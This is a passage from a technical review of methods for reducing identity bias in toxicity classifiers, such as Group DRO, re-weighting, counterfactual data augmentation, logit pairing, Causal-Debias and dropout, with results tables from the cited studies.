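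In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) found that balanced data often still contains the dependence the developer wanted to remove. Suppose comments containing "gay" are toxic as often as any others overall, but the short ones are mostly toxic and the long ones mostly harmless. A model could still learn to flag the word in short comments. Schrouff and colleagues also found that balancing can interfere with regularisation, the techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely.

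### Adding harmless text

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw allowed for this problem in their 2018 experiment. They sorted the Wikipedia comments by length and, for each affected identity term, added harmless text at each length until the toxic share of text containing the term matched that of the whole dataset.

We can estimate from the published percentages how much text this takes. The data had about 640 comments containing "gay", of which about 370 were toxic. Lowering the toxic share to 9.6% without removing any of those 370 would take about 3,800 comments in total, or about 3,200 more harmless ones. The team added 4,620 harmless texts for all the terms together.

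Harmless comments with these words were scarce, so the team used text from Wikipedia articles. It assumed that article text was harmless, and 99.5% of the 1,000 samples it checked were. To make sure that any improvement didn't come just from having more data, it also trained a control model with 4,620 random pieces of article text. It trained each model ten times.

| | Original | Random text added | Balancing text added |
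|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of FPR differences | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Sum of FNR differences | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

Adding the balancing text reduced bias, but adding the random text did not, so the choice of words mattered. The balancing text affected false positives more than false negatives, as the method should, and overall accuracy barely fell. But the evidence for lower bias comes only from the template sentences, in which the identity term is nearly the only clue. Encyclopedia articles are also written differently from comments, and the model may have partly learned that "gay" is harmless in encyclopedic prose.

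### Group DRO

All these weights are fixed before training starts, and they depend on how many comments a group has. A group can be large and still hard to classify. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead adjusts the weights during training according to how badly the model is doing on each group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replaced the usual goal, a low average error, with a low error on the worst group:

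minimise over all models: max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

Training reduces the loss, which is large when the model is confidently wrong. At each step, the algorithm multiplies the weight of group g by exp(η × loss on g), rescales the weights so that they sum to 1, and then updates the network with them. The constant η sets how fast the weights change. If η is 0.01 and two groups start with equal weights but their losses stay at 0.9 and 0.2, the first has about twice the weight of the second after 100 steps. Once the first group's loss falls below the second's, its relative weight starts to fall.

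In group DRO, a group is usually a combination of label and identity, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims. The error rate for that group is a false positive rate (FPR), while the error rate for toxic comments that mention Muslims is a false negative rate (FNR). Because group DRO targets whichever group has the highest error, it may well shrink one gap without addressing another.

Group DRO has a weakness in large networks, which can memorise their training data. The loss is then close to zero for every group, so the algorithm has no worst group to favour. In a test of recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs, plain training and Group DRO both classified only 41.1% of the worst group correctly. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty that prevented memorisation, accuracy on the worst group rose to 86.7% with Group DRO but fell to 37.8% with plain training. For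 BERT, the penalty did not help, but stopping the training early did.

Later work found that simpler methods often do as well. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tuned each method with 50 combinations of settings and trained every combination five times. With BERT on Civil Comments, the accuracy on the worst group was:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
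|---|---|
| Plain training | 61.3% |
| Re-weighting by label only | 67.5% |
| Group DRO | 69.9% |
| Discarding comments until all combinations are equal | 71.8% |
| Re-weighting all combinations equally | 72.0% |

The standard deviations were between 0.6 and 2.0 points, so the last three methods performed about equally well. Discarding data was also by far the fastest, averaging 5 minutes per pass across the four datasets, compared with 39 for Group DRO. Group DRO did clearly better on only one of them, a collection of sentence pairs, where it led by 8.4 points.

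Re-weighting by label uses no information about groups, yet it accounts for more than half of the improvement on Civil Comments. The plain model's worst group was probably a set of toxic comments, since these are rare and a classifier trained for average accuracy misses many of them. If so, much of the improvement came from catching more toxic comments in general, and it is weak evidence about the gaps between groups.

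Group labels still mattered for choosing the settings. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy with re-weighting fell by an average of 17 points across the datasets. Heavy weights are also risky in long training runs. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) describes a "catastrophic collapse" on Civil Comments when training gave extra weight to the rarer label or repeated its comments. The network probably memorises the few comments from the smallest group because it sees them so often.

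Balance also explains the success of a method that takes less compute, which is to retrain only the last layer of a finished network on comments it hasn't seen. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that this beat plain training only when the new data was better balanced than the original, although it had seemed to help rare groups even when the new comments were just as unbalanced. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that the gains came from a subtle effect of how networks represent their training data. A developer can therefore gain much of the benefit by balancing a small held-out set, without labelling groups in all the training data.

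### Re-weighting and Group DRO on Civil Comments

Methods with the same worst-group accuracy can differ a great deal on other metrics. Surana trained DistilBERT on Civil Comments in three ways: plain training, re-weighting and Group DRO. Re-weighting gave each comment a weight of N / (G × n), where N is the number of comments, G the number of combinations of identity and label, and n the number of comments in that comment's combination. This is group-class balance, except that Surana capped the weights at 50.

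Surana estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which redraws the test comments at random 1,000 times and takes the range covering the middle 95% of the results. The first table gives the ranking metrics. A low BPSN AUC means false positives for the group, and a low BNSP AUC means false negatives. Surana calculated BNSP AUC only for groups with at least 50 toxic test comments.

| Comments mentioning | BPSN plain | BPSN re-weighted | BPSN Group DRO | BNSP plain | BNSP re-weighted | BNSP Group DRO |
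|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Black people | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.839 | – | – | – |
| Muslims | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.894 | – | – | – |
| Christians | 0.912 | 0.972 | 0.938 | 0.951 | 0.831 | 0.903 |
| Jewish people | 0.850 | 0.928 | 0.883 | – | – | – |
| Women | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.892 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.926 |
| Men | 0.865 | 0.925 | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.857 | 0.914 |
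| Gay and lesbian people | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 | – | – | – |

Both methods raised the BPSN AUC for all eight groups and lowered the BNSP AUC for all four groups where Surana could measure it. The bootstrap intervals for these changes all excluded zero. Subgroup AUC did not change. The methods had lowered the scores of comments about these groups relative to other comments without making the model better at distinguishing abuse of a group from harmless comments about it.

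Under plain training, the model leaned towards false positives, with BPSN AUC lower than BNSP AUC for all four groups that had both figures. Re-weighting overcorrected this, leaving BNSP AUC lower for all four groups and the model leaning towards false negatives. Group DRO came closer to an even balance; the two AUCs were 0.866 and 0.855 for comments mentioning white people. Overall AUC fell slightly, from 0.940 to 0.926 with re-weighting and 0.928 with Group DRO.

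The other metrics look much less favourable. In the next table, the calibration gap is the calibration error for comments mentioning a group minus the error for comments mentioning no group. The error gap, in percentage points, is the same difference in the share of wrong decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

| Comments mentioning | Calibration gap plain | Calibration gap re-weighted | Calibration gap Group DRO | Error gap plain | Error gap re-weighted | Error gap Group DRO |
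|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 | 19.9 | 21.7 | 20.5 |
| Black people | 0.085 | 0.230 | 0.027 | 16.7 | 22.8 | 14.7 |
| Muslims | 0.061 | 0.092 | −0.014 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Christians | 0.032 | 0.049 | −0.008 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Jewish people | 0.134 | 0.160 | 0.011 | 11.6 | – | – |
| Women | 0.029 | 0.069 | 0.007 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Men | 0.033 | 0.085 | 0.010 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
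| Gay and lesbian people | 0.087 | 0.153 | −0.004 | 16.5 | 12.6 | 13.7 |

Re-weighting widened the calibration gap for every group. The evidence is strongest for comments mentioning white people, where the interval rose from 0.064–0.144 to 0.182–0.288. For the other seven groups, the intervals before and after re-weighting overlap. The error gap grew for four of the seven groups with figures and shrank for three. BPSN AUC improved for every group, so a developer who looked only at that metric would have missed the larger gaps.

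The change in the toxic share of the training data can't explain the wider calibration gaps. That change alone would have distorted the scores of comments mentioning no group the most, but their calibration error rose only from 0.010 to 0.025. Overfitting seems more likely. Re-weighting moved the scores of most harmless comments about the groups closer to 0 but moved a few close to 1, as we would expect if the network had memorised a small number of heavily weighted examples.

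Those few matter because a site may automatically remove comments with very high scores. In the three groups Surana examined, the plain model scored no harmless comment above 0.99. After re-weighting, 3.8% of harmless comments mentioning white people scored that high, as did 2.5% of those mentioning Muslims and 4.3% of those mentioning gay and lesbian people. These are only about seven, five and four comments, and some may be mislabeled as harmless. One of Surana's examples insults "the Nazi scum in Charlottesville", which many moderators would call rude. But another, a plain statement about how often the police shoot white and Black people, went from 0.68 to 0.99.

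Group DRO removed the calibration gap, in that every interval included zero, but it did so by worsening calibration for nearly everyone. The calibration error for comments mentioning no group rose from 0.010 to 0.118. Adding the gaps to these figures shows that calibration also worsened for seven of the eight groups and improved slightly for comments mentioning Jewish people. (Surana's abstract gives 0.118 as the global error, but the error over all comments was 0.134.)

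Surana's experiment may not have been a fair test of Group DRO. The method is supposed to favour the groups with the highest loss, but Surana reports that comments mentioning no group ended up with 83% of the weight. This is probably because Surana trained on batches of 16 comments. Nearly every batch contained comments that mention no group, so their weight rose at almost every step, while a rare group's weight could rise only when one of its comments was in the batch.

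### Corrections after training

A developer can also try to correct a model's scores after training. Surana tested three such corrections, and whether they worked depended on how the model had been trained.

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number, T, before the model converts it to a probability. A T above 1 pulls all probabilities towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them away. Surana searched for the best T for each of the three models and got 1.0, meaning no change. The plain model was already well calibrated overall. The re-weighted model was badly calibrated mainly on comments about the groups, which a single number for all comments can't fix. Group DRO had raised the scores of most harmless comments, and rescaling around 0.5 does not undo a shift in one direction. Subtracting a constant from every raw score might undo it, but Surana did not try that.

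Separate thresholds for each group barely helped either. For the plain model, they reduced the error gap from 19.9 to 19.7 points for comments mentioning white people but increased it from 9.3 to 11.2 for those mentioning Muslims. Surana blames harmless comments with very high scores, which no threshold can separate from toxic ones. The thresholds were meant to equalise total error rates, but none could have brought the rate for comments mentioning white people near the roughly 5% for other comments. About a third of the test comments mentioning white people were toxic, and the model separated them poorly from the harmless ones, with a subgroup AUC of 0.763. Separate thresholds might still have equalised the false positive rates, as Hardt and colleagues proposed, but Surana did not report those.

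The last correction is deferral, in which the classifier decides only the comments it is confident about and sends the rest to human moderators. Confidence means the distance of the score from 0.5. When the plain model deferred 30% of comments, its error rate on the others fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. The error gap almost vanished for comments mentioning women or men and fell to 3.7 points for those mentioning Muslims, but it was still 11.4 points for those mentioning white people. Many mistakes in that last group had confident scores, so they never reached a moderator.

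Deferral still worked for the re-weighted model, though less well. With Group DRO, the error rate rose as the model deferred more. Surana concludes that the model's confidence was no longer related to whether it was right, yet its AUC of 0.928 shows that it still ranked comments well. The upward shift in scores may be enough to explain the failure. If a harmless comment scores 0.3 when it should score 0.05, the score looks uncertain and the classifier defers a decision it would have got right, but it doesn't defer the harmless comments it wrongly flags at 0.99. If the shift is the cause, correcting it might make deferral work again.

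*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) had earlier found the opposite. It tested deferral on five datasets, including Civil Comments, which it split by whether comments mentioned Christianity. With plain training, deferral raised average accuracy but helped the worst group less than the others, and sometimes lowered that group's accuracy. The worst group would have done better if the same number of deferrals had been spread evenly across all groups. With Group DRO, deferral improved accuracy for every group.

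The two results conflict less than they seem to. Jones and colleagues' Group DRO models had similar accuracy in every group before any deferral, while the error rate of Surana's was still about 20 percentage points higher on comments mentioning white people than on comments mentioning no group. Surana also tested a single small model on subgroups of as few as 83 comments, and the bootstrap resampled the test comments without retraining the model. Another training run, particularly one that gave the rare groups more weight, could produce different results for Group DRO.

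## Counterfactual augmentation and causal debiasing

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds rewritten comments to the training data, whereas re-weighting only changes how much each existing comment counts. Suppose raters labelled "Her lawyer told her to keep quiet" non-toxic. A program compares each word with a list of identity terms, finds "her" twice, and writes a copy about a man, "His lawyer told him to keep quiet". The copy keeps the original's label, and the model trains on both versions.

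Swapping gender words depends on grammar, because "her" can become either "his" or "him". To swap the words in biographies, Chen and colleagues used software that identifies parts of speech to choose between the two.

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds a copy of each comment with its gender words swapped, which breaks the link between those words and the toxicity label. In the Jigsaw training set that Chen and colleagues used, 10.0% of the 24,969 comments about women were toxic, as were 12.1% of the 17,554 about men. If each comment had words for only one gender, CDA would produce 42,523 comments with female words and the same number with male words, and 10.9% of each set would be toxic. Kamiran and Calders' weights also equalise these shares, but CDA also makes "lawyer" appear with "she" exactly as often as with "he".

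Counterfactual data augmentation averages the associations of the words it swaps, so it can't remove an association with toxicity that the words share. Suppose 58% of comments containing "gay" and 10% of those containing "straight" are toxic, and the two words are equally common. After augmentation, the rate falls to 34% for "gay" and rises to 34% for "straight".

### Counterfactual logit pairing

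CDA supplies examples and relies on the model to learn from them that the identity terms are interchangeable. Garg and colleagues wrote that requirement into the training loss, in a method called counterfactual logit pairing (CLP):

loss = ordinary loss + λ × |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here g is the model's raw score, or logit, x is a comment, x′ is the same comment with its identity terms replaced at random, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The scores of 0.98 for "Some people are gay" and 0.02 for "Some people are straight" correspond to raw scores of about 3.9 and −3.9. With λ = 1, this pair adds 7.8 to the loss, twice the ordinary loss for scoring the harmless first sentence at 0.98.

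The penalty reduces the gap between the two scores without specifying what the shared score should be. With λ = 5, both sentences scored 0.14, whereas CDA left them at 0.82 and 0.11. A third method, blindness, replaces every listed identity term with the same placeholder and gave both sentences 0.61.

Garg and colleagues trained small neural networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, ten times for each method, and measured fairness on comments from another forum. They used 35 identity terms in training and held out 12 others to test whether the effect extended to them. The table gives their results in percentage points. The swap gap is the average change in score when one identity term replaces another. The FPR and FNR gaps are the average differences in false positive rate and false negative rate between pairs of terms.

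| | Swap gap, harmless comments | Swap gap, toxic comments | Swap gap, held-out terms (harmless) | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 14.0 | 24.1 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| CDA | 12.7 | 15.5 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Blindness | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| CLP, λ = 0.05 | 7.1 | 16.5 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| CLP, λ = 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 11.2 |

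A weak penalty improved all five figures, but the FNR gap barely changed, and Garg and colleagues did not report how much the ten runs varied. A strong penalty nearly eliminated the swap gap for the training terms and halved the FPR gap, but it widened the FNR gap by about a third. The overall AUC did not reflect these changes, staying between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. On comments with identity terms, the methods that narrowed the swap gap correctly classified more harmless comments but detected fewer toxic ones.

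To find out why, Garg and colleagues compared the λ = 5 model's predictions with the original model's. The new model missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 were toxic partly because of the particular group they named, so a model trained to ignore the group would be expected to miss them.

The other 56 need a different explanation. Perhaps CLP lowered the scores of comments about any group, which would have the same effect as raising the threshold for those comments. An identity term on its own averaged only 0.12 in the λ = 5 model, compared with 0.54 for the placeholder in the blindness model.

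CLP looked better on group metrics in *fairBERTs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on BERT and RoBERTa with Jigsaw comments about men and women. With BERT, the gap in the share of comments flagged fell from 6.7 to 1.6 points, and the gap in true positive rates (the share of toxic comments caught) fell from 8.2 to 1.8. The share of decisions that stayed the same after a gender swap rose from 85% to 99%, but accuracy fell from 93.3% to 89.1%. RoBERTa's results followed the same pattern, with a smaller loss of accuracy.

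Their training data probably explains much of this success. In their sample, 81% of the comments about women were toxic but only 11% of those about men, so a model could predict most labels from gender alone. If gender words cause most of the bias, a method that neutralises them will narrow the group gaps too. Ordinary comment data is much less skewed, and the words around the identity term account for more of the gap.

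### Causal-Debias

Developers can also use CDA earlier, while a model such as BERT is still learning general patterns of language, but the benefit may not last. In *Causal-Debias*, Zhou, Mao and colleagues (2023) measured stereotypes in ordinary BERT and several debiased versions before and after fine-tuning them to classify film reviews as positive or negative. On their test, where zero means no stereotyping, a version with CDA worsened from 0.25 to 0.47, while ordinary BERT improved slightly, from 0.35 to 0.29. Chen and colleagues likewise found that Zari, a version of the small encoder ALBERT trained with CDA from the start, had slightly larger gender gaps than ordinary ALBERT once they had fine-tuned both to predict occupations.

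Causal-Debias removes bias during fine-tuning. It assumes that every text mixes causal content, which determines the label, with non-causal content. In a film review, "good" and "bad" are causal, while "he" and "she" are non-causal. Non-causal words can still predict the label if, for example, the reviews in the training data praise men more often. The method tries to make the model rely only on relationships that hold whichever group a text is about.

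The method first collects training sentences that contain a group word, such as "she" or "father", or a stereotyped word, such as "nurse" or "engineer". It then copies these sentences with the group words swapped, as in CDA. Next it searches 183,060 sentences from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, a television comedy and spoken reviews, and adds to the training data those closest in meaning to the originals and copies. For a review saying that an actor "hasn't lost his touch", it made a copy about a woman and added a sentence about "a guy with impressive intelligence and passion". All three sentences counted as positive.

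The model then trains on the enlarged data with this loss:

loss = prediction loss + τ × (average risk over groups + variance of risk over groups)

The risk for a group measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels on texts about that group, and τ sets the weight of the fairness term. If the risks for two groups are 0.2 and 0.4, their average is 0.3 and their variance is 0.01. Equal risks of 0.3 would have the same average and no variance, so equalizing the risks improves the objective, but only slightly, because a twofold difference in risk adds only 0.01 to the term in brackets.

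Two groups can have equal risk, or equal accuracy, and still differ in their rates of false positives and false negatives. This may be why, in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the method removed BERT's accuracy gap for race while its gap in false positive rates grew.

Zhou and colleagues tested Causal-Debias on three tasks, none of which involved toxicity: judging the sentiment of film reviews, judging whether sentences are grammatical, and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. They measured bias mainly with SEAT, which checks, for example, whether a model represents male terms as closer to career words and female terms as closer to family words. After fine-tuning on film reviews, BERT's SEAT score for gender was 0.11 with Causal-Debias and 0.29 without it, and accuracy was about 93% either way.

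SEAT measures associations inside the model and doesn't count wrong decisions about any group. Chen and colleagues cite two studies that found no correlation between such internal measures and measures of a model's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues warned against reading their results as complete removal of bias. The SEAT scores are therefore a poor guide to how the method would change a toxicity classifier's FPR gap.

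When Wang and colleagues tested Causal-Debias on toxicity, they also left out the step that uses sentences from other sources, so that all their methods would train on the same number of examples. When Zhou and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, the version without those sentences reduced bias the least. A poor result for Causal-Debias in Wang and colleagues' comparison is therefore weaker evidence against the full method.

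### What "causal" means

Chen and colleagues call CDA a causal method too, but they mean the causes of the model's prediction. They change an identity word, hold the rest of the text fixed and see whether the prediction changes. Causal-Debias deals with the causes of the label, meaning the parts of a text that make it positive, grammatical or toxic.

A classifier can give the same scores when identity words are swapped and still rely on features that don't make a comment toxic. For example, if it ignores identity words but treats every mention of a mosque as a sign of toxicity, swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" won't affect its scores. Conversely, a classifier that used only the causes of the label should change its score when someone swaps the identity word in "That's so gay".

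Adragna and colleagues describe an older idea, counterfactual fairness, under which the prediction for a person should stay the same if that person's sensitive attribute, such as race, were different. Changing a word in a comment is a much smaller intervention, because a person who had grown up in another group might have written a different comment altogether.

In both CDA and Causal-Debias, people list in advance the words that should not matter, so neither method requires a program to discover causes in the data.

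### Swap gaps and observed gaps on the same comments

Chen and colleagues noticed that researchers usually tested CDA only with swap metrics, so they studied how it affected differences between groups in real comments. They fine-tuned BERT on the 42,523 Jigsaw comments about women or men and tested it on 5,448 others, training each version five times. They compared CDA with re-weighting using Kamiran and Calders' formula, with oversampling (repeating comments) and with undersampling (discarding them).

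In the table, an observed gap is the rate for real comments about women minus the rate for real comments about men. A swap gap is the same difference between female and male versions of each comment. A positive number means the classifier flags comments about women more often. All figures are in percentage points.

| | Flagged, observed | Flagged, swap | True positive rate, observed | True positive rate, swap | FPR, observed | FPR, swap |
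|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | −2.79 | 0.89 | −2.77 | 2.33 | −1.28 | 0.73 |
| CDA | −3.02 | 0.25 | −2.62 | 0.36 | −1.52 | 0.24 |
| Oversampling | −1.21 | 1.33 | 2.21 | 5.24 | −0.20 | 0.88 |
| Undersampling | −1.54 | 1.67 | 1.61 | 4.56 | −0.37 | 1.34 |
| Re-weighting | −1.44 | 1.44 | 2.09 | 4.92 | −0.39 | 1.05 |
| Oversampling + CDA | −2.09 | 0.18 | −1.11 | 0.39 | −0.79 | 0.15 |
| Undersampling + CDA | −1.90 | 0.11 | −1.66 | 0.14 | −0.57 | 0.11 |
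| Re-weighting + CDA | −1.76 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1.08 | −0.62 | 0.24 |

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) cut the swap gap, the difference in flagging when identity terms are swapped, from 0.89 to 0.25. It left the observed gap, the difference in flagging between groups in the original data, at about −3. Re-weighting roughly halved the observed gap, from −2.79 to −1.44, but raised the swap gap to 1.44. Each method improved the metric it was designed for but left the other unimproved or worse. Wang and colleagues later found that CDA lowered individual unfairness for every bias type, dataset and model they tried, but group gaps often grew.

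The first row shows why, since its two gaps have opposite signs. Changing a comment's gender words from male to female made the plain classifier more likely to flag it, yet the classifier flagged real comments about men more often. Something else in the comments about men must have outweighed this effect.

The simple occupation model that Chen and colleagues tested shows how this can happen. It is a "bag-of-words" model, which scores a text by adding up a weight for every word, so gender words and all other words contribute separately to the score. Swapping gender words changes only their own contribution. Setting their weights to zero therefore removed the swap gap but not the observed gap, because women's and men's biographies also differ in their other words. Multiplying the gender words' weights by larger factors widened both gaps, and negative factors reversed the direction of the bias.

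The same division gives only a rough picture of the Jigsaw results, because BERT doesn't simply add up word weights. If gender words contributed 0.89 points to the observed gap of −2.79, everything else contributed about −3.7. CDA removed most of the 0.89, which had been offsetting part of the rest. This should have widened the observed gap, which did grow slightly, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs.

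Re-weighting made toxic labels equally common for both genders in training, but the other words in comments about men were still associated with toxicity. A model can fit such data by treating female words as a stronger sign of toxicity. Re-weighting probably had this effect, which would explain why the swap gap in true positive rates more than doubled, from 2.33 to 4.92.

A larger share of the comments about men were toxic, so a classifier with identical error rates for both genders would still show a gap in flagging, and zero is not the right target. The gap for such a classifier would equal the difference in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates, or about −1.3 for these models, based on the published figures. Re-weighting came close, at −1.44.

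Oversampling moved the observed gap in true positive rates from −2.77 to +2.21. The plain model had caught a larger share of the toxic comments about men than of those about women, and oversampling reversed this. The size of the gap hardly changed, so an unsigned metric would not have shown the reversal. But the test set had only about 320 toxic comments about women and 270 about men, so each of these figures has a sampling error of nearly four points. With ALBERT, the gap shrank from −4.60 to −3.18 but did not reverse. The conflict over flagging rates also appeared with ALBERT, so it is the firmer result.

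The two metrics do not always conflict. On nearly 400,000 biographies, re-weighting reduced BERT's observed gap in true positive rates from 7.5 to 4.6 points and its swap gap from 1.5 to 0.4. In the bag-of-words model, the two gaps had opposite signs for only seven of the 28 occupations. When gender words and the rest of the text shift a prediction in the same direction, weakening one influence doesn't leave the other unopposed.

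### Using CDA and balancing together

Since CDA acts on the identity words and balancing acts on the observed rates, Chen and colleagues tried combining them. Undersampling with CDA produced an observed flagging gap of −1.90 and a swap gap of 0.11, both better than under plain training. Oversampling and re-weighting also improved both gaps when combined with CDA. Overall AUC was between 0.924 and 0.932 for every version of BERT, so none of the methods made the model noticeably worse at ranking comments.

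The combinations were a compromise on the observed gap, which undersampling alone had reduced to −1.54 and re-weighting alone to −1.44. With the swapped copies in the data, the model could no longer raise the scores of female words to offset the other words.

On the biographies, the researchers balanced the data first and then added the swapped copies. On Jigsaw, oversampling before CDA worked poorly, leaving the observed gap at −2.73. They therefore made the copies first and balanced them separately from the originals, according to each copy's new gender, which narrowed the gap to −2.09.

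For re-weighting they tried three ways of weighting the copies:

| Weight given to each swapped copy | Flagged, observed | Flagged, swap |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the original comment | −2.30 | 0.16 |
| Based on the copy's new gender | −1.82 | 0.65 |
| Always 1 | −1.76 | 0.33 |

They chose the last because it best balanced the two gaps. They based this choice on the same figures that appear in their main results, so the method may do somewhat less well on new data. They also tested only gender, with two groups. Religion would require swaps among several groups, and the other words in comments about each group could push the scores in different directions.

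### Where word swaps fail

A swap can only affect words on the list. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, even the strongest CLP penalty reduced the swap gap for held-out terms only from 9.1 to 7.6 points, and blindness hardly reduced it at all. The blindness model scored "Some people are Christian" at 0.16 and the same sentence with "Jewish" or "Muslim" at 0.61. Hiding the listed groups from the model had left a large difference between their scores and the score for "Christian", which was a held-out term.

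A list of pronouns and nouns would miss names, which can also affect a classifier's output. Li and colleagues found a BERT model that judged the sentiment of a review partly by the name "Sally". *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (2022) proposes using longer lists, swapping terms in categories such as race, which have few pairs, and using placeholders for categories such as the names of public figures, which have too many.

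Longer word lists include more words with several meanings. "Black" and "white" are also colours and surnames, so swapping them everywhere will produce some nonsense. Comments that mention more than one group are also difficult. Swapping every gender word in "He hit his wife" gives "She hit her husband", which is grammatical but describes a different event. Chen and colleagues suspect that their first way of combining methods failed on Jigsaw because of comments mentioning both women and men.

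The most serious difficulty is that swapping an identity term may change the correct label. Garg and colleagues note that a harmless comment about "black power" is more likely to be toxic if "black" is replaced with "white". If the new comment is toxic, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) would still label it harmless and train the model on that error.

The researchers hoped to limit this problem by applying the CLP penalty only to harmless comments, where they expected fewer such cases, but this made little difference. The swap gap on toxic comments still fell from 24.1 to 2.9 points. The network had learned nearly identical internal representations for all the identity terms in harmless comments, so it could no longer distinguish them in toxic comments either.

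*Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) proposes filtering the swaps. It uses a language model to calculate how likely a sentence is with each group's name in it, and applies the CLP penalty only to versions with similar likelihoods. This should exempt most attacks that rely on a stereotype about one group.

*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) tested this kind of filter with BERT on about 27,000 posts from the social network Gab and 11,000 from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The filter improved swap fairness and preserved or improved both classification performance and group fairness. However, a language model trained on biased text may assign a low likelihood to a harmless sentence when it mentions certain groups, and the filter would then exempt the swaps most needed to train the classifier.

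Sometimes the right judgement depends on who is speaking to whom, which may not be in the text. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) kept jokes the same and changed the stated identities of the speaker and listener. These identities affected whether leading commercial language models refused to produce a joke and what intentions they attributed to the speaker. Some of those differences may be stereotyping, but a joke about a group can reasonably seem more hostile from an outsider than from a member, so equal treatment is not always the right standard.

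Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) is unreliable even on sentences where swapping the identity term clearly shouldn't change the label. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested classifiers on short templates such as "hug" or "destroy" followed by an identity term. Models trained on swapped text treated groups more equally than the original model on the harmless templates. On the toxic templates, they treated groups less equally than the original model for every category except age, where the results matched. Garg and colleagues had found the reverse with English templates, where CDA widened the score gap between swapped sentences from 18.0 to 22.6 points on harmless sentences and narrowed it from 6.1 to 2.2 on toxic ones.

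## Dropout, attention regularisation and penalties on identity words

A developer can also leave the training comments as they are and change how the network learns from them. Dropout disables random parts of the network during training. Other methods add a term to the loss that penalises the model for relying on single words, or on words from a list of identity words. Developers who use a method without a list don't have to decide which groups to protect, but they will find it hard to predict which group's errors the method will reduce.

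### Dropout

At each training step, dropout sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. Developers turn dropout off after training. They normally use it to limit overfitting, since a network can't depend heavily on a value that may be missing at the next step. BERT applies dropout at a rate of 10% to the values passed between layers and to the attention weights, which determine how much each word's representation draws on the other words.

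Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, suspected that a higher dropout rate would also weaken gendered associations. If "nurse" and "she" often occur together, attention reinforces the association between them. Interrupting that link more often should make the model use other words.

They gave BERT Large 100,000 extra steps of general training on Wikipedia text, after its original million, with rates of up to 20%. They also added dropout to ALBERT, whose public version has none. Then they ran four kinds of test:

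- **Pronouns:** how closely the model's readiness to link "she" to a profession follows the share of women in that profession.
- **Similarity:** whether the model rates "A nurse is walking" as closer to "A woman is walking" than to "A man is walking", and does so more for professions with more women.
- **Completions:** how many words per sentence template the model supplies mainly for one gender's names.
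- **Biographies:** how steeply the gap between women's and men's true positive rates rises with the share of women in an occupation, when the model predicts occupations from real biographies.

Zero is ideal on all of them.

| | BERT, usual dropout | BERT, more dropout | ALBERT, no dropout | ALBERT, 5% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Similarity | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
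| Completions | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance on pronouns (F1) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The pronoun and similarity scores improved in both models, although BERT became worse at resolving pronouns in general. These are the best results from a search over several rates, so they probably overstate the method's benefit a little.

The score on the biography test did not change. This test is the most relevant of the four to toxicity classifiers because it uses real text and compares error rates between groups. Webster and colleagues point out that a model with no concept of gender would score zero on the other tests, whereas equal performance on biographies might require a model that has learned that women and men are described differently. They also warn that some of the biographies are mislabelled.

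Dropout has no group-specific target, so it hides "gay" from a model no more often than it hides "idiot". *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023) warns that the model may also fail to learn desirable associations. Dropout's effect on each group's error rates depends on what else the comments contain. If abuse of one group usually includes several insults, the model can lose one clue and still detect it. But if abuse of another group depends on a single coded word, the model may start to miss it, which would widen the gap in false negative rates (FNR). In Wang and colleagues' test of BERT on Civil Comments, dropout cut the FNR gap for gender from 12.0 points to 3.5 but raised the gap in false positive rates (FPR) from almost zero to 1.5.

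### Spreading attention

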